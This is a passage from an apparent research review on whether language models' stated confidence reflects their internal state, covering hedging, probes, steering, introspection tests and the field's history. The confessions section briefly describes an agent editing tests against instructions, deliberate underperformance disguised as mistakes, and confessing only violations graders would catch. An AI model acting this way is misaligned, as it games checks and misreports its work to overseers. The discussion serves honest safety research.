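After the training, the models' answers showed hesitation, self-questioning and self-correction much more often, but their internal confidence did not fall. The models had apparently picked up a cautious style from the DeepSeek-R1 text. Models can also sound more certain than they should. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's output, got only 6% of the questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but had an average decisiveness of 0.68.

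Prompting with the MetaFaith instructions raised the reasoning models' accuracy but barely changed their faithfulness. There was no comparable test of fine-tuning in the style of Eikema and colleagues, whose experiments covered only short factual answers.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

The mismatch also appears in numerical confidence ratings. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and, on eight multiple-choice tasks, compared the rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

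The correlation between the models' ratings and their probabilities was 0.48 when both were averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt. Across individual questions within a single combination, it averaged only 0.135. A model's ratings can therefore be higher on tasks where its probabilities are higher, yet give little indication of which answers to doubt, which is the information a system needs to decide whether to show or withhold each answer.

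Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to the range of the ratings. Many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, leaving little room for ratings to differ between questions. Models post-trained to follow instructions had slightly higher correlations than pretrained ones (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but their ratings were further from their probabilities and less well calibrated. Putting praise or criticism before the question raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" that passes on only some of the model's internal confidence.

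### The case for faithful hedging

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that models should aim for faithful hedging despite these results. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models cannot reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones.
2. They can in principle detect their own uncertainty.
3. A properly hedged error misleads people less than a confident one.
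4. So faithful hedging is an attainable goal for questions that a model's knowledge does not settle.

Yona and colleagues limit their argument to factual questions with clear answers, asked of a model without tools. Their main evidence that models can't separate right answers from wrong ones is AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85, along with the right answers a model would lose by abstaining at that level. They add that probes trained to detect truth generalize poorly. An opponent could reply that the truth is encoded somewhere in the network and researchers only need better probes. Yona and colleagues welcome that search but doubt that one representation of truth covers every obscure fact.

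Their doubt is reasonable for obscure facts, but not for everything models do. After training, Wu and colleagues' small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well in competition mathematics. The argument also doesn't depend on the gap being permanent, because hedging is useful for as long as the gap lasts.

The central claim is that models can detect their own uncertainty. To hedge appropriately, a model with 60% confidence in an answer only needs to detect that confidence and choose words that match it, whether or not the confidence is justified. Developers can check the match without external information because the confidence and the words come from the same network. The fine-tuning results support the claim for short answers.

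However, measures of confidence in reasoning models disagree, so it is less clear than the argument assumes which one hedges should match. Yona and colleagues use resampling as the standard, so "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Users can understand and test that meaning, but a model's hedges could meet this standard and still conflict with its token probabilities.

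Suppose a model has 100 answers in which it is 60% confident, and 60 of them are right. If the model abstains, the user loses the 60 right answers. If it states them all flatly, the user gets 40 confident errors. If it says "probably" each time, the user gets the 60 right answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong. Yona and colleagues propose to define a hallucination as a confident error, so that a suitably hedged mistake would count as a hypothesis. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a guess.

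This example assumes that the model's intrinsic confidence is calibrated. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, "probably" would still be faithful, but it would mislead the user. A model can therefore hedge faithfully without knowing which of its answers are wrong, but how useful the hedges are to the user depends on how closely the model's consistency follows its accuracy. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their own method passes on any overconfidence in the original model.

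### Objections about users and tools

Yona and colleagues respond to the objection that users prefer confident answers by saying that their proposal does not apply to creative work, where invention is welcome, and that in longer text a model can flag one date or one line of code without interrupting the rest. This shows that hedging need not be annoying, but not that users would choose a model that hedges over a confident one. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's responses in 83% of comparisons, but this doesn't settle the question, because the alternative was a response from a model that had also been asked to express uncertainty. Yona and colleagues accept that users would have to learn to expect and interpret doubt.

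Yona and colleagues think awareness of uncertainty becomes more important when a model can look things up with a search engine. The model needs some sense of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust a result that conflicts with what it learned in training. They cite work showing that current search agents look up far too much. Tests that grade only the final answer would miss this, because a model that misjudges what it already knows can still find the right answer by searching.

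### Style without substance

A model could also learn to hedge where people usually do, without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this risk, giving the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. Because models are often unsure about rare things, this model would get a fairly good faithfulness score. Experiments show a similar pattern in stated confidence, which often depends more on how famous the subject is than on whether the model knows the fact.

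The reasoning-trained models have the reverse problem, since they learned to sound hesitant while their internal confidence stayed high. The conditional score does little to guard against this mismatch, because it gives 0.75 to a model that is half-sure of everything. Yona and colleagues call for tests that change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes too.

The concern is smaller for Eikema and colleagues' method, but it still applies. They based the hedges on the model's disagreements with itself, so a rule about rare names would fit the training data only as far as it predicted those disagreements. But the model could fit the data using any cue in the question that predicted them, including cues that another model could use just as well.

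### Consistent and wrong

A model can be perfectly faithful while always giving the same wrong answer. If it says "Sydney" every time someone asks for Australia's capital, its intrinsic confidence is 100%, so "The capital is Sydney" is faithful and "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure" is unfaithful. Yona and colleagues still count the unhedged answer as a hallucination. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples but about as many consistent ones, so faithful hedging would flag a smaller share of mistakes as models grow.

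Yona, Aharoni and Geva defend this result with a thought experiment. Suppose a model learned a false belief from conspiracy forums and holds it with great confidence. Training it for calibration would teach it to say, "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would hide how strongly it holds the belief. Showing that confidence would be honest in Lin and colleagues' sense, and it would be useful for safety because people can correct a false belief more easily if the model states it openly.

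The defence works only if the model's repeated answers reflect what it represents internally. If a model had learned to always give the same false answer to a question while its activations represented the true one, no resampled answer would contradict the false one. Its intrinsic confidence would be 100%, and it would get a perfect faithfulness score for stating the falsehood without hedging.

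## Whether a confidence report comes from the model's internal state

A system could pass most of the tests described so far without examining itself. Suppose a developer has a chatbot answer thousands of questions, sorts them by type, and records the success rate for each type in a table. A small program then identifies the type of each new question and shows the success rate for that type after the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot gets 95% of capital cities and 20% of long multiplications right, the user sees 95% after every capital and 20% after every multiplication.

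These numbers are perfectly calibrated as long as the success rates hold. On a test with 100 questions of each type, their AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.88, above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for existing confidence signals. But this comes entirely from telling capitals apart from multiplications, and among the capitals alone the AUROC is 0.5. The developer could add a second column that lists how often the chatbot contradicts itself on each type of question, and choose hedges to match. If the chatbot were about equally consistent on questions of the same type, the system would also get a high faithfulness score.

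But the table contains nothing about the chatbot's state when it answers. If someone altered the network so that it could no longer name the capital of Australia, the program would still print 95%. The program is like the friend with the spreadsheet in Kapoor and colleagues' analogy, except that a user would mistake its numbers for the chatbot's own report.

A system that reads its confidence from a table lacks introspection, which here means a self-report that comes from the internal state it describes and not from outside cues. Researchers can test for introspection in two ways. They can change the internal state, keep the question the same, and see whether the report changes. They can also test for privileged access, which a model has if it predicts itself better than an equally informed outsider does. The system with the table has no privileged access, because an outsider with a copy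 of the table would do as well. The 2022 cross test with two Anthropic models was an early comparison of this kind, and its results were mixed.

### What models learn when they train to predict themselves

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They compared the predictions with two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency measures how concentrated its probability is, whichever option gets most of it. With p for the probabilities of the M options and H for their entropy,

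$$\mathrm{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the new questions were to the training data. On new kinds of arithmetic, which resembled the old ones, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model gave high predictions to many medical questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the expected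 score from guessing among four options. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets, but they learned to track accuracy later and only on questions close to the training data.

Near its training data, a model behaves a little like the table because it has learned which kinds of question it gets wrong. Further away, it relies on the consistency of its own answers, which is closer to a self-report. Semantic entropy is zero when a model always gives the same wrong answer, and this signal misses such errors too. The predictions also come from a modified copy of each model, which Yax and colleagues trained to make predictions but which could no longer answer the questions.

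### Confidence and the decision to commit

Most confidence statements come from models without this kind of training. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what those statements reflect, using a design adapted from neuroscience. In the original experiment, a rodent chooses left or right by smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Whether it waits shows how sure it is of its choice.

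In phase 1 of the adapted version, a model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence in the answer. Neither request mentions abstaining. In phase 2, the model sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to commit to the answer or abstain. If it commits, a fictitious user sees the answer. If it abstains, the user sees "I don't know". Each confidence rating can then be compared with whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it.

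The experiment used three measures of confidence from phase 1:

- a label from a ten-step scale that runs from "No chance" to "Almost certain";
- a number from 0 to 100;
- the calibrated log-probability, which is the probability the model gave to the option it chose, after fitting a temperature on separate questions.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro without reasoning first. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the models abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, and in every combination they abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

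For each measure, Kumaran calculated what the paper calls the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Combinations with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
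| Confidence label | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Confidence number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Calibrated log-probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 | 2 of 8 |

(The numbers leave out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where over 98% of its ratings were 100.)

So stated confidence predicted correctness fairly poorly and the model's next action better. The calibrated log-probability predicted both about equally well. The gap for stated confidence did not depend on the wording of phase 2. The standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gap for confidence labels across the eight combinations was still +0.16.

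The pattern also held for four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on) on four benchmarks, including free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for confidence labels was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of +0.16. The comparison with log-probabilities is less useful here, because a reasoning model has usually determined its answer before it reaches the answer token. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probabilities in four of the seven combinations where both were available.

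### Is the decision just a cut-off?

Stated confidence may predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, but this gap doesn't prove that it contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% for 50 answers, of which 30 are right, and 40% for another 50, of which 20 are right. The model then abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.60. The gap is 0.40, even though the model only applied a cut-off to a poor estimate of correctness.

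Kumaran sets this account against one in which stated confidence has a second component, unrelated to correctness, that reflects how ready the model is to commit. To decide between them, the analysis treats the calibrated log-probability (LP) as the best available measure of the model's evidence for its answer, and fits a straight line that predicts verbal confidence (VC) from it:

$$\mathrm{VC} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{LP} + \varepsilon$$

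The residual ε is the part of stated confidence that the log-probability doesn't explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is noise and should predict nothing. If stated confidence also reflects readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

The results fit the two-component account. For confidence labels, the residual predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In several combinations, answers with a lower residual were more likely to be right, yet the model was more likely to abstain on them. In the reverse analysis, the part of the log-probability that stated confidence didn't explain still predicted correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). In a related analysis that also controlled for correctness,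 adding a measure of each SimpleQA question's difficulty made very little difference.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because noise in stated confidence would predict nothing only if it affected the report but not the decision. The model might instead use a single, imperfect internal estimate of whether it is right for both. When that estimate is too low, the model would report low confidence and also be more likely to abstain. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness, as it did in the experiment. The analysis therefore shows that the report and the decision share something unrelated to correctness, but this could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about being right.

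Kumaran partly allows for this, noting that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is honest in Lin and colleagues' sense, whereas one that reports its willingness to answer when asked for its chance of being right describes itself accurately but answers a different question.

### Evidence from inside Gemma

Kumaran also trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after its answer, before it received any request to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probe directions were almost exactly at right angles. Activations along the decision direction fell into two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.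 So the decision to commit or abstain was largely settled before the request.

At the end of the question, the AUROCs were only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. This counts against the idea that the model looks up its confidence by type of question, as the table does. But between these two points Gemma processed the answer options as well as its own answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the signal comes from the model's choice alone.

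The steering test then changed the internal state directly. Kumaran compared Gemma 4's average activations on the 100 answers with the highest confidence ratings and the 100 with the lowest, and took the difference as the direction for stated confidence. Kumaran removed the part that this direction shared with the equivalent one for log-probabilities, then added or subtracted the rest while the model was deciding whether to answer or abstain on 200 other questions. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the abstention rate was already low.

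The steering experiment shows that a state connected with stated confidence can change whether the model abstains, which the correlations could not show. It doesn't settle whether that state is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, because steering either one would change how often the model abstains. The test covered only one model. In Gemma 3, the directions for stated confidence and log-probability were too similar to separate. Kumaran compared steered runs with unsteered ones, not with runs steered in random directions, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the network.

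### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the network

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation in three smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). They had each model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict its success rate from its activations before it started answering. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state if asked only for a rating.

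The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). This is only weak evidence that they are unrelated, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, and compared the two sets. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. The network's representations of its accuracy and of what confidence to state were thus about as unrelated as random directions would be.

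The relationship between confidence and accuracy got worse when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. By a different measure, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". They suggest that effort on a hard problem registers as engagement, which inflates confidence on the problems the model struggles with most. This hypothesis gives researchers a reason to ask for confidence separately, as Kumaran did.

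The researchers then steered each model's activations until its stated confidence roughly matched the probe's estimate of its chance of success on each question. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on maths problems from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information they need to state their confidence accurately but fail to use it. The probe results support the claim that models have this information, at least for models of this size answering questions with checkable answers. But the corrected numbers are not introspective reports, because the probe learned from graded answers and the steering makes the model state whatever number it receives. The same steering could make a model state the numbers in the developer's table. The probe also reads the activations before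 the model has tried to answer, so it may partly detect the difficulty of the question.

Training may connect a model's confidence reports more directly to its internal state. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training cut the gap between Llama-3-8B's average confidence and its accuracy from 52 percentage points to less than 5. The training mainly changed how the later stages of the network turn internal activations into a confidence statement, rather than simply lowering confidence everywhere. This is consistent with the model reading out uncertainty that was already there. Cacioli's model learned to state useful confidence from labels based on its repeated answers, but he cautions that this result doesn't show any change in the model's underlying ability to monitor itself.

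### Tests of privileged access

The best-known evidence that models can introspect comes from experiments on things other than confidence. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. They then asked both to predict what the first model would do in new situations. The first model's predictions were more accurate and better calibrated.

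Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this experiment shows privileged access, but they point out that the model may be simulating itself. It could predict its answer to a question by answering the question as usual. No outsider can do this as well, but it doesn't require the model to monitor its own state. Singh and colleagues also describe a stricter standard from Song and colleagues (2025), under which a model introspects only if its self-reports are more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same computation or less. Song and colleagues found that some apparent successes fail this test.

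A model could also know facts about itself without observing itself. Singh and colleagues cite Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features. The models could then report the weights accurately, and the experiment had strong controls against their inferring the weights from the prompt. But the training may have stored a description of the weights along with the weights, in which case the model recites the description. This would be much like the table, except that the numbers are stored inside the network.

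Experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations have turned out to be weaker evidence. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), for example, gave models sentences with such labels and asked them to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models or better. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell to roughly that of always choosing the more common label. The models had probably learned about the sentences rather than about their own activations.

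Anthropic's concept-injection experiment (Lindsey, 2025) avoids this problem because the input contains no clue. The researchers added a vector representing a concept to the activations of Claude models, then asked the models whether anything had interfered with their state. The models detected the change at a rate above chance. Singh and colleagues object that the models might only have noticed something unusual. They tested this on four open models, since Claude's activations are not available outside Anthropic. In a condition they call "gaslight", the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. The models often reported an injection even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases.

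This result limits what a model's report of an injection can tell us, but it doesn't show that the reports are unrelated to the model's state. A general signal that something is unusual would still be useful for confidence, since it would give the model a reason to hedge. Singh and colleagues also set a stricter requirement, which they call second-order computation. The report must come from a representation that is about another representation, not just from a state that varies with it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large would detect injections without meeting this requirement. The requirement matters for claims about self-awareness, but a reliable causal link between the state and the report would be enough to tell whether a model is guessing.

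Even a causal link can mislead, because asking about a state can change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate their wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 after each turn of a conversation, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Where ratings and probe readings had a significant positive relationship, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read afterwards. Asking about the length of the last response shifted the probe readings as much as asking about feelings did.

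Steering the models along the probes' directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings passed the causal test. But they mostly reflected the model's state after it was asked for a rating. A rating was most closely linked to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, so a rating of focus might follow interest instead. The ratings were not of confidence in an answer, where the same problem may be less severe. Still, even if a confidence statement matches activations recorded while the model makes it, the statement may not match the model's state when it answered.

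Models seem to have some access to their internal states, but it is partial and hard to distinguish from the use of clues in the text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) takes a similar position in its title.

### Confessing misconduct and admitting ignorance

Joglekar and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained models to "confess" to their failings. According to Yona and colleagues, this worked for deliberate safety violations but did not carry over to hallucinations. They conclude that a model can't learn to report errors it doesn't represent internally, so hallucinations are not just bad behaviour that training can correct.

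Confessions and confidence reports need different information. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to edit the tests, and the agent edits them anyway. The instruction and the edit are both in the model's context, so it can find the violation by comparing them. Anyone with the transcript could do the same, so the confession requires no introspection. A model that invents someone's birthday leaves no such evidence, because an invented date looks just like a remembered one. Any sign that it was a guess has to come from the model's internal state. Some misconduct is also hard to detect from the transcript. For example, if a model deliberately gives a weaker answer than it could, the answer may look like an ordinary mistake.

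The conclusion that models don't represent their errors seems too strong for hallucinations in general. Probes often find information about correctness that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect, as they did in Cacioli's small model. So a model might fail to report a hallucination because it never learned to use the information it has.

A single figure for how often models confess to hallucinations would mix two different cases. If a model gives a different birthday each time someone asks, it has a sign that it is guessing, and an honest confession would mention this. If it gives the same wrong date every time, the signs of error are much weaker, though Tan and colleagues found that probes still detect some of them. A model that is sure of the wrong date and reports no failing is mistaken rather than dishonest.

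This also affects how developers should train confessions. If they penalize a model for every error it fails to admit, they punish honest mistakes along with concealment, and the model could avoid the penalty by admitting to a possible error in every answer. Those admissions would be as uninformative as hedging everything equally. Confessions of misconduct have a different weakness if the reward depends on whether they match what a grader found, because a model that admits only to the violations graders usually notice will score as well as one that admits to all of them. This is the "human simulator" problem from the diamond scenario, and it is most serious for misconduct that leaves no trace in the transcript.

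## How mainstream researchers took up the work

In 2022, only a small group of people who read each other's drafts were asking whether language models could honestly report what they know. Within three years, most of the main conferences on language processing and machine learning included new ways to score a model's confidence. Surveys of this larger field gave different reasons for the work.

### The circle of 2022

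Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of Oxford and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published their paper in May 2022, and Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs in July. Evans and Hilton commented on a draft of the Anthropic paper. Both groups thanked Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report with the diamond scenario; Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU; and Daniel Ziegler, who had worked with Christiano on training models to summarize text from human feedback.

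The ideas about honesty came from the same people. Lin and colleagues drew their definition of honesty from three works. Evans co-wrote one of them, *Truthful AI*, and Christiano's report was another. The third was Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. All 22 of its authors also co-wrote "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", which has 36 authors.

Both groups took much of their method from elsewhere, though. DeepMind researchers had found promising calibration on MMLU with their Gopher model, which led the Anthropic researchers to try different multiple-choice formats. The Anthropic researchers also took many of their questions from BIG Bench, whose contributors had already shown that calibration improves with model size. Lin and colleagues compared their work with papers from mainstream language-processing conferences, including one in which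 Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a second model to predict whether a question-answering system would be right, so that the system could refuse to answer when it would probably be wrong.

### From preprints to conferences

The work then spread through the usual academic venues:

- **2023.** Kuhn and colleagues presented semantic entropy at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. At EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, Manakul and colleagues presented SelfCheckGPT, and another group presented LM-Polygraph, software for estimating the uncertainty of language models.
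- **2024.** A survey of the field appeared at NAACL in June, and ACL published at least three new uncertainty methods in August. Kapoor and colleagues published a version of their work at the first Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP. Semantic entropy reached *Nature* in the same year.
- **2025.** Liu and colleagues presented their survey of uncertainty quantification in August at KDD, a large conference on data mining.

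Geng, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that there had been a lot of recent research but no comprehensive overview of it. A year later, the KDD survey had to explain how it differed from three earlier surveys.

It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the 2022 papers, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after Anthropic's paper. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in less than three months. From then on, anyone selling or using a chatbot had a practical reason to want to know which of its answers were wrong.

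### Different reasons for the same measurements

Kadavath and colleagues began their paper by saying that they would eventually like to train honest AI systems. They also wanted to use self-knowledge to study how honesty generalizes from easy questions to hard ones and from one subject to another, because they worried about how AI systems would behave in unfamiliar situations. Later work mostly dropped this second aim, but it is why they tested P(IK) so extensively on kinds of question that its training had not covered.

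Lin and colleagues opened with the everyday problem of hallucinations and argued that calibrated confidence would help users judge how far to trust a statement. They turned to honesty on the second page, so the later emphasis on users was already half of the original case. They also wanted calibration for statements that nobody can check yet, such as economic forecasts and answers to open problems in mathematics.

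| Work | Year | What the authors want confidence estimates for |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2022 | Telling users how far to trust a statement, and making models honest |
| Kadavath and colleagues | 2022 | Training honest AI, and studying how honesty generalizes |
| Geng and colleagues | 2024 | Reducing the risks from factual errors, and getting better answers |
| Liu and colleagues (KDD survey) | 2025 | Making models reliable enough for high-stakes uses such as medicine and law |
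| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* | 2026 | Preventing misleading results |

Liu and colleagues say that reliability in practice would mean people could check the low-confidence answers and rely on the others. In medicine, a system could send uncertain diagnoses to a specialist, which they say could cut diagnostic errors by up to 41%. They don't mention honesty. For this purpose, the score has to identify the doubtful diagnoses, and one computed by outside software would do as well as one the model reports about itself.

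The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* shows how researchers have divided up the subject since 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues treated calibration, self-knowledge and explainability as parts of honesty. The survey has separate chapters on alignment, hallucination, uncertainty and explainability, but none on honesty. The uncertainty chapter has a subsection on verbalized uncertainty, next to calibration. A short passage near the end discusses how uncertainty and alignment are related. This is a sensible way to organize a very large literature, but it separates the question of whether a model's confidence is accurate from whether the model is telling people what it represents internally.

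### How the surveys describe the 2022 papers

The KDD survey reasonably presents P(True) as a method for estimating uncertainty about a prediction, but a footnote wrongly gives its original name as P(IK). P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct, while P(IK) is its estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it can answer correctly.

The mistake matters because P(IK) was the part of the paper most directly about the model's knowledge of itself. P(IK) has no entry in the survey's table of 35 methods or groups of methods. The survey describes other methods that train a model, or an add-on to it, to estimate confidence, but it doesn't cite Kadavath and colleagues there. A reader would learn that Anthropic had found a way to ask a model whether its answer was right, but not that it had also trained models to predict what they knew.

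The survey also misdescribes the work of Kadavath and colleagues, who used "none of the above" with existing multiple-choice questions and had the model judge its own samples one at a time as true or false. The survey says they measured confidence by turning the model's sampled answers into a multiple-choice question and adding "none of the above".

The survey cites Lin and colleagues, by contrast, only for CalibratedMath, which it lists among benchmarks for reasoning and mathematics. It cites a different paper for verbalized confidence. The survey describes the benchmark accurately but does not explain the purpose of the experiment.

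*From Calibration to Collaboration*, a position paper from the University of Southern California (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), puts Kadavath and colleagues among those who simply prompt a model in different ways to probe its confidence. That fits P(True) but not P(IK), which required training on graded answers. None of these errors affects a survey's advice about which method to use, but they suggest that researchers adopted P(True) as a tool and paid less attention to the experiments on self-knowledge.

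### Whether the mainstream needed the safety papers

One could argue that mainstream researchers would have arrived at the same methods anyway. For most of the methods, the earlier literature supports this.

Nguyen and O'Connor were already testing the calibration of language-processing models in 2015. The sampling methods also grew out of earlier work. In 2016, Yarin Gal, later one of the three inventors of semantic entropy, and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed estimating a network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Malinin and Gales published a method for estimating uncertainty in models that generate text in 2021, and Gales later co-wrote SelfCheckGPT. Grouping answers by meaning had a forerunner in work by Jiang and colleagues, who used machine translation to paraphrase answers and then added up the probabilities of the different wordings.

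The same is true of abstention, given the work of Kamath and colleagues, and to some extent of confidence stated in words. Lin and colleagues claimed that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. This claim looks too strong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, prompted GPT-3 to state its uncertainty on simple trivia questions in 2020. They don't cite a paper from the same year in which Mielke and colleagues trained a chatbot to match its wording to its chance of being right.

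A smaller set of contributions supports the case that the safety papers influenced mainstream research. Asking a model to judge its own answer became a standard baseline under the name Kadavath and colleagues gave it. The *Nature* paper on semantic entropy presented its main result partly as a disagreement with them about how well models know what they don't know. Kuhn and colleagues also discussed a question from safety research, whether their method would work on a deceptive model.

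The 2022 papers also tested whether a confidence score reflected the model's knowledge of itself. Lin and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 was just basing its confidence on the size of the numbers in a sum, and Kadavath and colleagues checked whether each of two models predicted its own successes better than the other's. Someone who only wants to catch wrong answers has little reason to run these tests, because a score that works is useful wherever it comes from. So it seems likely that calibration and sampling methods would have developed without the safety papers, especially after ChatGPT, but that fewer people would have asked whether models know anything about themselves. This is impossible to check, and citations to a paper often don't show that later work depended on it.

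### Methods for users that nobody tests on users

Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 papers that propose uncertainty methods for language models to see whether research meant to help users does so. They found the papers through two surveys from 2024 and the references in them. They kept only methods whose stated purpose was to improve people's decisions by conveying uncertainty, and left out methods meant to improve a model's reasoning. Their sample therefore can't show how common this purpose is in the field. Devic and colleagues think that researchers who have this purpose pursue it badly, for three reasons.

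The first is that the test questions look little like what people ask chatbots. Devic and colleagues looked at the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used. Seventeen tested factual question answering or common sense, but in a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, only 6.3% of requests were factual questions. Fifteen were multiple choice, which real requests almost never are. The researchers then checked each benchmark against four criteria, which they had adapted from research on explaining AI decisions:

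| Criterion | Benchmarks that meet it |
|---|---|
| It has a meaningful connection to a task people might want help with | 6 of 22 |
| It also has realistic questions | 5 of 22 |
| People find the questions hard or laborious | 9 of 22 |
| A bad decision could do harm | 0 of 22 |

Only two benchmarks met the first three criteria, and both consist of real Google searches. TriviaQA, which Kadavath and colleagues, Kuhn and colleagues and many others used, fails the first criterion. Devic and colleagues point out that the only people likely to need an answer to a trivia question are quiz contestants, who wouldn't be allowed to use a chatbot. GSM8K fails the third because most people can do grade-school maths.

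These judgements are debatable. Trivia questions are a convenient way to test whether a model can tell what it knows, even if nobody would ask them. The criticism is fair when aimed at researchers who say they want to help users, but it applies less to the 2022 experiments, which mainly tested what models could do.

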